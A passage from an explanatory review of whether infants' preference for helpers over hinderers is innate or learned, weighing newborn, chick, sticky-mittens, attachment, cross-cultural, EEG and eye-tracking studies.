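Newborns in Experiment 2's control group had no reliable preference overall, but in the first trial they looked longer at the downward push (22.8 seconds against 12.9). A general liking for upward pushes therefore can't explain why other newborns preferred the helping video. But newborns evidently do respond to physical features of these pushes even when there is nobody to help. The control group's tendency to look longer at the downward push accounts for about a quarter of the overall difference between the two conditions (5.9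 of 21.4 seconds).

Experiment 3 was a preregistered replication, but it had no control group. Geraci and colleagues had planned one, but Geraci was changing universities and lost access to newborns. The replication makes it more likely that newborns really look longer at the helping video, but it doesn't show whether they do so because the video is social.

Even a larger control group of the same kind could not separate the effect of the first ball's attempts to climb from the effect of how the two balls' movements relate, because making the first ball inert removes both. In the helping video, the push continues the climber's uphill movement, whereas in the hindering video the push reverses it, so newborns might simply prefer movements that match. The timing of the movements could matter too. *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion*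 reports that chicks with no prior visual experience respond to how the movements of several agents are timed relative to each other, although they preferred unpredictable timing.

Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that newborns may have responded to such features, so their preference may be social but not moral. They also suggest that the visual system itself might pick out friendly interactions. Spelke could accept all this, since she thinks babies are interested in social engagement from birth.

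It is also unclear whether newborns saw the climber as having a goal. The climber had no eyes and moved only 1.5 cm on each attempt. If newborns can infer a goal from that, it is odd that the much older infants in Hamlin's earlier experiments needed to see the climber gazing uphill.

Finally, the newborns were choosing between events rather than characters. The balls looked identical, and Geraci and colleagues did not show the helper and hinderer by themselves afterwards. A newborn could enjoy watching a push without forming any view of the ball that did the pushing, which would not be social evaluation. The result is also compatible with learning by simple association, which has to start from some event that infants find pleasant. If newborns enjoy watching two balls move together, they could later come to like characters who take part in such events.

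### Whether five days is long enough to learn

Geraci and colleagues think newborns are very unlikely to have learned this preference. Fetuses can learn sounds and flavours, but they can't see animations in the womb. People constantly move towards and away from newborns, but an approach may lead to a heel prick or a cuddle. In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*, Hamlin adds that five-day-olds sleep much of the time and see poorly at a distance, so they could hardly have followed one person helping another unless it happened right in front of them.

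The argument is persuasive for helping but weaker for approach. A newborn gets many more feeds than heel pricks, so an approaching person usually brings something good. *Rethinking the study of newborn sociality* objects to the common assumption that newborns' behaviour is largely independent of experience, since newborns need almost continuous social contact and can learn a lot from it. But for such learning to explain the result of Experiment 1, a newborn would have to extend what it had learned about people approaching *it* to one ball approaching another, which seems a lot to expect within five days.

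The newborn results are good evidence that babies have some unlearned bias in what they like to watch. It is less certain whether that bias has anything to do with helping. Hamlin says the study "doesn't settle" the debate about whether morality is innate, but thinks it favours the view that parts of morality are.

### Why older babies in 37 laboratories showed no preference

It is strange that newborns would show a preference that Lucca and colleagues did not find in hundreds of infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Woo and colleagues, who include Hamlin, partly attribute the failure to find it to the hill show, but the newborns watched a hill show too.

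Their other two suggestions, that reaching is a cruder measure than looking and that babies were wary of strangers after the lockdowns, could explain the difference. Newborns only had to look at a screen from a parent's lap, with no stranger offering them puppets. According to the show notes for *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast *It's Innate*, Hamlin has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory but not online. This fits the idea that unfamiliar people or places interfere with infants' responses. Researchers could easily test this by showing the newborn videos to six-month-olds and measuring how long they look. If reaching and strangers were the problem, six-month-olds should look longer at helping too.

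Alternatively, newborns may have the preference and then lose it. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* describes a study in which infants aged three to four months looked longer at shapes chasing each other, while those aged five to six months looked longer at shapes moving independently. If the preference for helping also fades, a preference that appears later might have a different source, and we would learn little about it from the newborn results.

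The most likely explanation may be that the two studies measured different things. The newborns watched the pushes themselves, whereas the older infants had to remember which character had done what and then choose between them.

### What else newborns prefer to look at

Other experiments make an unlearned interest in social events more plausible. According to *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, newborns look longer at patterns that, like faces, have more elements in the upper half. *Newborns early attuning to hand to mouth coordinated actions* reports that two-day-olds preferred watching a hand that grasped to one that didn't, but only when the movement was directed away from the body.

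Newborns also seem to like things that come towards them. *Newborns' perception of approach and withdrawal from biological movement* (Roberti, Addabbo and colleagues, 2024) found that babies a few hours old looked more at a figure walking towards them than at one walking away. The figures were point-light displays, in which a few moving dots suggest a walking body. But *Trajectory Discrimination and Peripersonal Space Perception in Newborns* (Orioli, Filippetti and colleagues, 2017) found that newborns also prefer to watch objects moving towards their own body, so the interest in approach need not be social.

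Some of these preferences are narrow. Two-day-olds prefer an upright chicken made of dots to an upside-down one, but *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reports that newborns show no preference between a normal point-light walker and one with its dots scrambled. *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* found that newborns looked longer at an object that sped up and then slowed down than at one moving steadily, but showed no such preference for an object that slowed down and then sped up.

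An infant with a general idea of living things should arguably pass all these tests, whereas one that responds to a few specific cues might pass only some. *I like the way you move* describes a similar disagreement about how babies come to recognise animate motion. Some researchers think babies have core knowledge of it, while others think they are born attentive to certain cues and learn the rest.

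Newborns may also look longer at something because it is unexpected, rather than because they like it. In *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*, Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) suggested that newborns looked longer at unnatural motion because it violated an expectation. In a 2015 study, newborns looked longer at a hand making a physically impossible grasp than a possible one. Geraci and colleagues cite it among studies showing that newborns prefer natural, goal-directed hand actions, although it found the reverse for possible and impossible grasps. The newborns in Catania might therefore have looked longer at helping because something about it was unexpected.

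### Hatching chicks in the dark

Researchers can't raise human babies without human company, but they can closely control the early experience of chicks, which walk and see soon after hatching. In a controlled-rearing experiment, the chicks hatch in darkness and see almost nothing until the experiment begins, so a preference on first sight can't come from earlier visual experience.

In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) found that chicks with no visual experience approached dots moving like a hen, but also dots moving like a cat, a potential predator. The researchers think the preference draws chicks towards animals in general, and that imprinting then teaches them which animal to follow. Human infants could similarly come to like helpers by starting with a crude interest in certain movements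 and learning the rest from the people around them.

In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) tested 240 chicks on something closer to social interaction by letting them approach either two point-light hens walking face to face or two walking back to back. Females spent slightly more time near the hens that faced each other (d = 0.2), but males had no preference, and chicks of both sexes were about equally likely to approach either pair first. Zanon and colleagues had expected a sex difference because male chicks are less sociable. They also point out that chicks tend to follow the direction in which a point-light figure seems to walk. This would draw them toward the hens that faced each other and away from the other pair, so the chicks may not have recognised an interaction.

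Morandi-Raikova, Zanon and Vallortigara (2026), in *The naive brain detects face-to-face biological motion*, then compared the brains of 18 female chicks. In a region often compared to the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a gene that marks recent brain activity was more active on the right side in chicks that had seen the hens facing each other. The direct comparison between the two groups, with only nine chicks in each, fell just short of statistical significance.

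The chick experiment most similar to helping and hindering gave a null result. De Roni, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions*, showed dark-hatched chicks a 90-minute video in which one coloured square repeatedly hit another. The second square, the victim, kept approaching the first without touching it. The chicks could then approach either square. 214 chicks made a choice, and another 207 never moved or were too distressed. The planned tests, which journal reviewers had approved in advance, found no preference for the victim in either sex. In an unplanned analysis, chicks favoured the victim when it appeared on the right side of the screen but not when it appeared on the left.

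The female chicks that had seen the attacks divided their time almost evenly, with 49% near the victim. Defenders of innate social evaluation have nonetheless cited this experiment as support. In the newborn paper, Geraci and colleagues write that female chicks may avoid an aggressor more than its victim.

In controlled-rearing studies, researchers can withhold one kind of experience from chicks, or give it to a randomly chosen group, whereas with human newborns they have to argue that five days was too short for them to learn the preference. This control is still incomplete because chicks that hatch together can have social contact in the dark, so De Roni and colleagues suggest hatching them in separate compartments in future. Even then, a positive result would show only that a bird's brain can produce such a preference without visual experience, not that a human brain does.

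### What a decisive newborn study would look like

No independent laboratory appears to have published a replication of the newborn experiments. A good replication would involve several hospitals, ideally in different countries, and parents who couldn't see the screen. It would also need a better control than an inert ball. Researchers could show some newborns a climber that tries to get *down* the hill, so that the downward push helps it. A third pair of videos could separate helping from matching movement.

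| Pair of videos | If newborns like upward pushes | If they like matching movement | If they like helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber tries to go up, and another ball pushes it up or down | Upward push | Upward push | Upward push |
| Climber tries to go down, with the same two pushes | Upward push | Downward push | Downward push |
| On level ground, a ball can't get past a barrier; one ball copies its attempts, another moves the barrier | No preference | The ball that copies | The ball that moves the barrier |

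Reversing the climber's goal also reduces the number of babies needed. If newborns' preference is as strong as the 64% estimated for older infants, researchers would need about 165 babies per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference from an inert control. With the reversed goal, they would need only about 42 per group, because the two groups should prefer opposite pushes. The barrier videos are riskier because newborns may not understand them, so a null result would mean little.

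To test social evaluation itself, researchers would have to make the helper and hinderer different colours and show them alone after the events. They could also let the newborns choose which one to see. In DeCasper and Spence's experiment with stories, newborns controlled which recording they heard by how they sucked on a dummy. If newborns sucked in whatever way brought up the helper, whether it had helped by pushing the climber up or down, that would be much better evidence that they like the helper than a longer look at a video.

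## Comparing infants whose experience differs

One approach is to test newborns, who have had little time to learn. Another is to compare older infants who have had different experiences. If infants learn to like helpers from their own actions or from how people treat them, their preferences should vary with their experience.

Random assignment gives the clearest answer. If a coin toss decides which infants get extra experience, the two groups should be alike on average in genes, parents and temperament, so a later difference between them probably comes from the experience. But laboratory training is brief, and researchers cannot ethically withhold care from a baby.

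Comparisons between families cover months of real care, but families also differ genetically, and babies influence how their parents behave. Comparisons between cultures cover the widest range of upbringings. However, cultures differ in so many ways, including how used babies are to screens and strangers, that it is hard to tell which difference matters. These comparisons are better for finding out how widespread a preference is than what causes it.

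### Helping three-month-olds pick things up

Most babies begin to reach for things deliberately at four to six months. In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave 30 three-month-olds earlier experience of picking up objects. The infants wore "sticky mittens" with Velcro on the palms, and a toy bear and a ball had matching Velcro, so a clumsy swipe was enough to pick up a toy. The researchers randomly assigned each infant to use the mittens for 200 seconds either before or after a test of how the infant understood someone else's reaches.

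The study used Woodward's test, in which an actor wearing a similar mitten repeatedly reached for one of two toys before the toys swapped places. Of the 15 infants who had already used the mittens, 11 looked longer when the actor then grasped the other toy than when she grasped the original toy in its new place, compared with 4 of the 15 who had not yet used them. If using the mittens made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

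*Exploring infant action processing* points out that acting also gives infants more opportunities to watch the action, so the infants might have learned from watching rather than acting. Later experiments by Sarah Gerson and Amanda Woodward count against this explanation. Infants who only watched a matched amount of reaching with mittens did not come to see the toy as the actor's goal.

Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed 17 follow-up studies and found consistent evidence that sticky mittens training changes how infants see other people's actions, but only weak evidence that it improves infants' own reaching. In one study, trained infants went from reaching and grasping 12% of the time to 30%, while infants who had only watched a parent move toys and bring them to the infants' hands went from 5% to 12%. Both groups improved about two and a half times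 over, but the trained group started well ahead. Later papers reused these two groups as comparisons, so there are fewer independent tests than papers.

### Teaching, tuning and triggering

Even a clear training effect doesn't show that infants learned the ability from the training, because experience can contribute in different ways:

- Experience *teaches* an infant something if the content comes from the experience, as when a child learns a dog's name by hearing it.
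- It *tunes* a capacity if the infant already has the capacity and experience adjusts it. Infants prefer people who speak the language they hear around them, as Hamlin and Tan (2020), in *The Emergence of Moral Responses and Sensitivity*, report. They have to learn which language that is, but perhaps not to prefer what is familiar.
- It *triggers* a capacity if the infant needs the experience in order to use the capacity, but the experience doesn't supply the content.

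The clearest example of triggering comes from Skerry, Carey and Spelke's *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants* (2013). They randomly assigned 60 three-month-olds to three minutes with sticky mittens, three minutes with mittens that didn't stick, or no training. All the infants then watched someone reach in an arc over a barrier for a ball. After the barrier was removed, only the infants who had used sticky mittens looked longer at the same arched reach, now unnecessary, than at a direct one.

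These infants had trained at a table without barriers, so the training could hardly have taught them that people take a detour only when something is in the way. In a further experiment, trained infants showed no preference if the barrier had stood behind the ball and blocked nothing. Skerry and colleagues concluded that infants already expected people to act efficiently, and that training helped them recognise what the person was reaching for. They acknowledge that infants might have learned this expectation by watching people during their first three months.

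If infants already had the expectation, they should sometimes show it without training. In the experiments mentioned earlier, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019, *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*) found that three-month-olds sometimes do. When a gloved hand picked up the ball, infants looked about equally long at arched and direct reaches (18.0 and 16.8 seconds). When the hand's touch made the ball light up, they looked longer at the unnecessarily arched reaches (15.4 seconds against 12.4), and a replication found a larger difference (12.2 against 7.8). The difference disappeared if the hand stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later.

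Liu and colleagues suggest that young infants struggle to see how fingers lift a ball but easily understand a toy that sticks to a mitten on contact. This would explain why training helps and why its effects are narrow. Trained infants recognise the actor's goal only if she wears the same mittens and reaches for the same toys. Infants may therefore learn a small fact about mittens and toys from the training, which triggers a much more general expectation about efficient action.

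The mittens may also have made untrained infants look less capable than they are. In an exploratory comparison, Liu and colleagues found that untrained infants' preference for looking at the unnecessary arch grew as the hand became easier to see, from a mitten to a glove to a bare hand. But the mittens can't fully explain the untrained infants' poor performance, because Sommerville and colleagues had earlier shown 16 untrained infants a bare hand in Woodward's test, and those infants didn't distinguish a new goal from a new path.

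Tuning could explain that result. Woo and colleagues propose that three-month-olds see reaching as purposeful but have no strong expectation about whether people reach for particular objects or to particular places. Repeated reaches for the same toy in the same place fit both possibilities, so an infant who starts out thinking them equally likely will still think so afterward and has no reason to find either test event surprising. If an infant's own reaching has made it, say, 80% confident that people reach for objects, the same reaches leave it at 80%, and it should be surprised when the actor takes the other toy.

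These infants do revise their expectations when the evidence is clearer. In one experiment, an actor kept reaching to the same place, whatever object was there, then moved to a new seat, so his arm had to take a new path. Infants looked longer when he reached somewhere else (15.0 seconds) than when he reached to the old place for a new object (9.3 seconds). They had apparently learned that he wanted to reach that place, not just how his arm moved.

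### Whether training changes whom infants prefer

No published study appears to have tested whether sticky-mittens training affects infants' preference for helpers. The closest result is in *Scaffolded reaching experiences encourage grasping activity in infants*, which reports that successful grasping made three-month-olds pay more attention to faces, as did moving a toy attached to their hand. Infants who are more interested in faces might follow a helping show more closely, but that wouldn't necessarily make them prefer the helper.

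*How to Help Best* links the different choices of 8- and 15-month-olds in the box show to how well they understand two-step actions. This is indirect evidence that understanding actions affects whom infants favour, because 15-month-olds differ from 8-month-olds in many other ways. Researchers could isolate the effect of practice by teaching a random half of a group of 8-month-olds to open boxes and take out toys. If the trained infants then chose as 15-month-olds do, practice would have changed whom they prefer.

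However, it would probably have done so by changing what they thought the bear wanted, not by teaching them to like helpers. To test whether infants can learn to like helpers, researchers would need a show in which all the infants already understood the character's goal. They could then vary what infants learn about helping. For a few weeks, some infants could watch scenes in which everyone laughs and cuddles after one character helps another, while others watch scenes in which everyone does so after one character hinders another. Afterwards, all the infants would choose between a new helper and a new hinderer in an unfamiliar kind of show.

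| What experience does | After scenes that reward helping | After scenes that reward hindering |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches the preference | Infants prefer the helper | Infants prefer the hinderer |
| Tunes an existing preference | Infants prefer the helper more strongly | Infants prefer the helper less strongly |
| Triggers a preference | Infants prefer the helper | Infants prefer the helper, if merely watching such scenes is enough |

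The experiment would need a third group that watched neither kind of scene. Without it, a difference in how strong the preference was between the other two groups could come from a change in either one. A few weeks of videos might also be too little to undo months of contrary experience at home, so failing to reverse the preference would be weaker evidence than reversing it.

### Infants' own experience of care

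Attachment theorists think infants form *internal working models*, expectations about close relationships based on how their caregivers treat them. Susan Johnson, Carol Dweck and Frances Chen were the first to measure these models directly in infancy, in 2007, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Infants Able to Distinguish Positive/Negative Parenting, Study Shows*.

Dunfield and Johnson (2015), in *Variability in social reasoning*, describe an experiment with 21 infants of about a year old. Ten were securely attached, meaning that they sought comfort from their caregiver when upset and accepted it. The infants watched a large "mother" ball climb a steep hill and leave a small "baby" ball crying at the bottom. They then saw the mother either come back or carry on without the baby. Securely attached infants looked relatively longer than insecurely attached infants when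 the mother carried on, as though they had expected her to return.

The difference only just reached statistical significance, so even if the study measured the true difference exactly, an identical repeat would have only about an even chance of reaching significance again. Two later studies with similar animations make the finding more credible, but they were also small, with 30 and 35 infants, and were run by overlapping groups of researchers.

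The later studies distinguished between types of insecure attachment. *At the intersection of social and cognitive development* (2010) reports that securely attached infants expected babies to seek comfort and caregivers to provide it. Insecure-resistant infants expected babies to seek comfort but caregivers to withhold it, and insecure-avoidant infants expected babies not to seek comfort. In the study of 35 infants, securely attached infants expected the baby ball to prefer a responsive mother, while insecurely attached infants expected it to prefer an unresponsive one.

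That last result is the closest to social evaluation, but the infants were predicting someone else's preference. None of these studies let infants choose between the two mothers. An infant might expect other babies to go to the unresponsive mother and still want the responsive one.

### Why attachment might not affect the liking for helpers

Dunfield and Johnson noted that only about half of the infants in the attachment studies were secure, and that the pooled results for secure and insecure infants looked like chance. They reasoned that if attachment affected the liking for helpers in the same way, studies of the hill show should also have found little preference overall. Yet at the time, most infants in those studies seemed to favour the helper or to expect the climber to do so.

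The puzzle is less striking now that 37 laboratories have repeated the hill experiment and found that 49% of infants chose the helper. An even split could also occur if half of infants preferred helpers and the other half preferred hinderers. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be worth measuring attachment and helper preference in the same infants. If 74% of secure infants and 54% of insecure ones chose the helper, for an average of 64%, a study would need about 90 infants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, several times as many as in any of the attachment studies.

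Dunfield and Johnson's own explanation is that the characters in the two kinds of show have different goals. The climber wants to get up a hill, whereas the baby ball wants its mother. They tested this by asking university students to describe a ball's goal. Secure and insecure students gave similar descriptions when the ball was only trying to climb, or only trying to get a larger ball's attention. When the larger ball sat at the top of the hill, so the small one could have wanted either to reach the top or to have company, insecure students were less likely than secure students to say it wanted company.

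The result suggests that attachment may affect which goal people notice in an ambiguous scene, although a study of students can't show what infants notice. If the same is true of infants, experience of care could change their reactions to comforting without affecting how they evaluate someone who opens a box. A null result with the hill show would then be weak evidence about whether infants learn to evaluate comforting.

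In *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?*, Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) propose that infants start with more than associations. By association alone, a baby could learn that screaming leads to relief without any idea of a mother who responds because she cares. Thomas and colleagues argue that infants who cannot yet use language already understand care as an intimate, altruistic and unequal relationship, in which the more capable individual uses its abilities for the other's benefit. They cite evidence that infants distinguish intimate relationships from merely friendly ones and have different expectations of large and small individuals when one of them is in distress.

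They speculate that this understanding may be common to all cultures and help infants learn who cares for whom where they live. If so, the attachment results would be an example of tuning. All infants would understand what caregivers are, and their own experience would teach them how much to rely on them. But the results would also fit infants who had learned everything about care from being cared for. The attachment studies can't separate these accounts because every infant in them had received a good deal of care.

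### Genes and babies' effects on their parents

A link between attachment and expectations might come from genes rather than care. Dunfield and Johnson describe a proposal that variants of the gene for the oxytocin receptor affect both how much attention infants pay to emotional events and how secure their attachment is. Oxytocin is a hormone involved in social bonding. Infants with one variant might then be more secure and also respond differently to the crying ball, even if their parents treated them no better. Studies that link a single gene to behaviour have often failed to replicate, so this proposal may be wrong. But parents pass on genes as well as habits, so a warm parent may still have a baby who likes helpers partly because the two share genes that make people sociable.

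Babies also change how people treat them. Kärtner and Köster describe research in which mothers and babies influenced each other from the first month. Mothers talked and smiled in response to their baby's attention, which made the baby pay attention. By the third month, the babies were also cooing and smiling, and mother and baby each prompted the other to continue. An attentive baby may therefore receive more responsive care and also follow a puppet show better. A researcher who measured both only once, at six months, might wrongly conclude that the care had improved the baby's social evaluation.

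Random assignment could solve both problems. Researchers could offer a random half of families a programme that helps parents notice and respond to their baby's signals, then test all the babies with helpers and hinderers. If the programme changed both the parents' behaviour and the babies' preferences, neither genes nor the babies' temperament could easily explain the change in preferences.

Siblings offer an easier comparison. Unlike a first child, a second child can watch people help, scold and obstruct an older sibling every day. Siblings inherit their genes from the same two parents, so comparing first and second children within families would remove most of the genetic difference between households. Other differences would remain, since parents have more practice and less time with a second child.

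### Evidence from different cultures

Parents' values affect some early social behaviour. In the research that Kärtner and Köster review, babies began to look into their mothers' eyes and smile at them more towards the end of the second month, but only where caregivers valued this. Where people prefer a quiet, calm baby, caregivers may let a smile pass unnoticed.

Culture also affects how toddlers help. Some mothers see helping as a child's own choice and tend to ask, plead and explain, while others see it as an obligation and make serious, insistent requests. Kärtner and Köster report that this difference affects whether toddlers help out of a sense of shared responsibility. These findings don't show that social evaluation also varies across cultures, because caregivers can respond directly to smiling and helping but can't encourage a baby's private liking for one puppet over another in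 the same way.

Hepach and Herrmann's *The Development of Prosocial Attention Across Two Cultures* (2019) comes closer to testing how children respond to helping, although the children were aged three to nine. A short video was shown to 128 Kikuyu children in Kenya and 83 children in Germany. In one version, a man stacking cans or putting away shoes dropped the object he needed, along with an irrelevant one, and reached towards them while a woman watched. In the control version, the objects moved by themselves with nobody there.

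Before anyone picked anything up, children across the whole age range in both countries looked more at the object the man needed, but only when there was a man who needed it. They evidently worked out what would help him. The researchers matched the objects' movements in the two versions, so movement alone can't explain the difference.

The similarity is less certain than the total of 211 children suggests. The analysis included only children who looked at either of the dropped objects, which left 68 of the 83 German children but only 76 of the 128 Kenyan ones. The actors were Western in both countries, which may have made the video less engaging in Kenya. The study also measured only whether children knew what would help, so it doesn't show whether they liked people who help.

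A more informative comparison would test infants under a year old from communities where babies see very different amounts of helping between other people. Babies in one community might spend all day among many relatives, for example, while those in another spend it mostly with one parent. Local researchers would need to check that babies in each place understood the protagonist's goal and were comfortable with the person offering the puppets. Otherwise, a baby who had never seen a puppet might appear not to care about helping.

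## Reading brain waves, gaze and pupils

A baby who doesn't reach for the helper may have no preference, or may not have followed the show. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from reaching alone, and usually can't from total looking time either. An eye tracker can help, because it records where on the screen an infant looks from moment to moment and how wide the infant's pupils are. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp through a cap of electrodes, so researchers can see how the brain responds in the first half-second after a picture appears. Neither method requires infants to choose anything or take a toy from a stranger, but researchers still have to infer liking from the measurements.

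### Averaging out the noise

The brain's response to a single picture is hard to distinguish from noise caused by blinks, movement and unrelated brain activity. So researchers show the picture many times, line up the recordings at the moment it appeared, and average them. Activity that follows the picture at the same delay each time remains, while the rest tends to cancel out. The average is called an event-related potential (ERP), and a recognisable peak or trough in it is called a component.

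Averaging *n* recordings divides the noise by √*n*. Suppose, for illustration, that the noise in a single recording has a standard deviation of 20 microvolts. If an infant sees 20 pictures of the helper and 20 of the hinderer, the difference between the two averages has noise of about 6 microvolts, or about 9 with 10 pictures of each. The differences between helpers and hinderers in the studies below are only 1.5 to 3.3 microvolts, so one baby's result means little until researchers average it with many others.

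The two brain-wave components that matter most here are the P400 and the Nc. The P400 is a positive peak over the back and sides of the head, roughly 400 milliseconds after a picture appears. It tends to be larger when infants see purposeful actions, such as pointing at an object, so researchers link it to social perception. The Nc is a negative wave over the front and centre of the head, at about 300 to 700 milliseconds, and it is larger when infants pay more attention.

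### Whether the helper or the hinderer gets the larger response

*The neuropsychology of infants' pro-social preferences* (Gredebäck, Kaduk and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to use ERPs to study helpers and hinderers. Fourteen six-month-olds watched an animated hill show, which their families had also played at home on the two previous days, and then saw still pictures of the helper and the hinderer, one at a time. The P400 was larger for the helper (2.36 microvolts against −0.96), and the Nc did not differ reliably. The researchers had randomly assigned the two shapes to the roles, so the infants had to be responding to what they remembered about each character.

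Another 14 infants saw the same pushes applied to a ball that had no eyes and never moved on its own. Their P400 did not differ reliably between the two pushers. Gredebäck and colleagues did not compare the two groups directly, but by a rough calculation from their published figures, chance would produce a gap this large between the groups only about 1% of the time. More than a third of that gap comes from the control group, whose P400 was somewhat larger for the character that pushed *down*.

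However, the control removed the climber's bouncing along with its goal. After the helper pushed the climber to the top, the climber bounced three times, which the inanimate ball could not do. Scarf and colleagues had proposed that infants like the helper because they enjoy the bouncing, and this control cannot separate that explanation from one based on the goal.

*Infants’ neural responses to helping and hindering scenarios* (Tan and Hamlin, 2022) repeated the test with 42 six-month-olds and 32 twelve-month-olds, using hill videos without a bounce. The P400 again differed and the Nc again did not, but the P400 was now larger for the *hinderer* (5.40 microvolts, against 3.27 for the helper). Tan and Hamlin trust their result more because their sample was larger. The bounce or the viewing at home might also explain the reversal, but no one seems to have tested either.

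Soleimani, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants’ Sociomoral Evaluations*, found the larger response to hinderers again with a different show. They tested 73 infants of the same two ages with puppets that helped a cow open a box or stopped it. As they had predicted, the P400 was larger for the hinderer (9.43 microvolts against 7.88). Chance would produce differences as large as those in the two studies about 3% and 4% of the time, so neither result is strong alone. They are more convincing together because the second was correctly predicted for a new show, though both come from Hamlin's laboratory.

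Licht, Addabbo and colleagues (2023) report a different pattern in *Neural signatures to prosocial and antisocial interactions in young infants*. The Nc was larger for antisocial events than for prosocial ones, which suggests that attention does play a part. According to Soleimani and colleagues, the P400 in that study did not differ between the two. They object that the infants had seen only two events of each kind beforehand, and that the recordings were lined up with a picture in which nobody had yet helped or hindered. An optical imaging study, *Cortical Activation to Social and Mechanical Stimuli in the Infant Brain*, also found no difference between helping and hindering. But it measured blood oxygen, which changes far more slowly than brain waves, and each infant saw only three events of each type.

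### Toddlers' brains and their parents' sense of justice

Jason Cowell and Jean Decety (2015) studied older children, aged 12 to 24 months. PsyPost's *parents views on justice affect babies moral development* gives their total sample as 73, but Tan and Hamlin report that the EEG results came from 25. While the children watched the hill show, Cowell and Decety compared activity in the left and right front of the brain. Earlier research had linked greater left-side activity to wanting to approach something and greater right-side activity to wanting to withdraw. During the hindering scenes, the toddlers' brain activity shifted towards the pattern linked to withdrawal.

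This difference has not replicated well. Tan and Hamlin found it at six months but not at 12, although 12-month-olds are closer in age to Cowell and Decety's toddlers. Soleimani and colleagues found it at neither age.

Cowell and Decety also recorded ERPs. *Social information affects adults’ evaluation of fairness in distributions* describes a larger response to prosocial scenes than to antisocial ones, 300 to 500 milliseconds after they appeared. Tan and Hamlin report a difference in the Nc too. As a group, Cowell and Decety's toddlers did not reach for the helper more often than the hinderer. But according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Infants’ Moral Development Affected by Parents’ Views on Justice*, the differences in their ERPs predicted which of them preferred prosocial characters. Those differences were also related to their parents' sensitivity to injustice.

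If these correlations are real, an even split between helper and hinderer can hide meaningful differences between children. Tan and Hamlin found no such link between the Nc and reaching, although they measured the Nc in response to the characters alone, not to scenes of helping and harming. The only link they found was the opposite of the expected one. Twelve-month-olds whose brain activity suggested more approach after helping than after hindering were less likely to choose the helper.

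The correlation with parents' values doesn't show whether social evaluation is learned, because genes could also explain it, as with attachment. Cowell and Decety wrote that the link might reflect "biological or socioenvironmental influences", or more likely an interaction between the two.

### Where infants look while the climber struggles

Tan and Hamlin (2021), in *Mechanisms of social evaluation in infancy*, tracked the eyes of 34 five-month-olds during the hill show without a bounce. The infants watched six videos, saw the helper and hinderer side by side for 30 seconds, then repeated both steps. Across the two tests, 17 of the 34 infants looked longer at the helper. In an unplanned analysis, infants looked longer at the helper in the second test alone (4.4 seconds against 3.4), so some may have needed more than six videos to follow the story.

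While the climber was struggling, 18 infants looked at the hilltop at least once and 16 never did. The 18 later spent 55.8% of their looking time on the helper, reliably more than half. Across all 34, infants who looked at the hilltop more tended to favour the helper more (a correlation of 0.52). Perhaps only some five-month-olds understood where the climber was trying to go, and those infants liked the character that got it there.

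That would explain why average preferences are so small, but the evidence is preliminary. Tan and Hamlin had not planned to divide the infants this way. Their planned measure, how often infants looked back and forth between the climber and the hilltop, correlated with the preference at 0.46. They tested 21 looking measures, so about one would probably have seemed significant by chance. The correlation of 0.52 would survive a strict correction for 21 tests, but the correlation of 0.46 would not. The eye tracker also recorded infants' gaze only 47% of the time on average, so some of the 16 may have looked at the hilltop without being recorded.

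Infants who like looking at high places might also like characters that go up. Tan and Hamlin reply that such infants should have looked longer at the helper while it pushed the climber uphill, and that how long infants looked at it during the push did not predict their preference. But the correlation between the two was 0.17, and with 34 infants the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5.

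Alternatively, the infants who looked at the hilltop may simply have been paying more attention, which would make them better at evaluating a helper but also at learning a simple association.

### What pupils can add

Pupils widen in dim light and when people are aroused, whether pleasantly or not. Tan and Hamlin kept the brightness constant and found that the infants' pupils widened less after hindering than after helping. As the character left the scene, the infants' pupils were 0.06 mm wider than before the video if the character had hindered, and 0.23 mm wider if it had helped.

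If hindering upset the infants, we would expect the opposite. Tan and Hamlin tentatively suggest that infants lost interest as the hinderer left. But at that point the infants looked at the climber for 2.7 seconds, compared with 1.3 after helping, which doesn't look like a loss of interest in the scene. The pupil changes also did not predict which infants preferred the helper.

Pupil measurements in older children have also been inconclusive. Hepach and Herrmann expected children's pupils to widen when a man needed help and narrow once he got it, as earlier research with two-year-olds suggested. They found no such systematic changes among the three- to nine-year-olds they tested in Kenya and Germany.

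### From a different response to an evaluation

The argument that infants' brains evaluate helpers is based on two brain waves, the P400, which is thought to reflect social perception, and the Nc, which is thought to reflect attention. Helpers and hinderers produce different P400s but similar Ncs, which would mean that infants respond to the characters socially and don't just find one more eye-catching.

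The weakest step is the claim that attention doesn't differ. In the experiment by Gredebäck and colleagues, the Nc was 1.8 microvolts larger for the helper, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 microvolts larger for the hinderer to 4.8 microvolts larger for the helper. An Nc difference as large as the P400 difference is well within that range.

Familiarity could also matter. Infants see the helper and the hinderer in equally many videos, but they may not look at them for equally long. In Tan and Hamlin's eye-tracking study, infants looked at the climber for 6.4 seconds and the hinderer for 3.4 seconds during the hindering, but divided their attention more evenly between the climber and the helper. If infants in the EEG study watched the same show in the same way, the hinderer's picture may have been less familiar to them.

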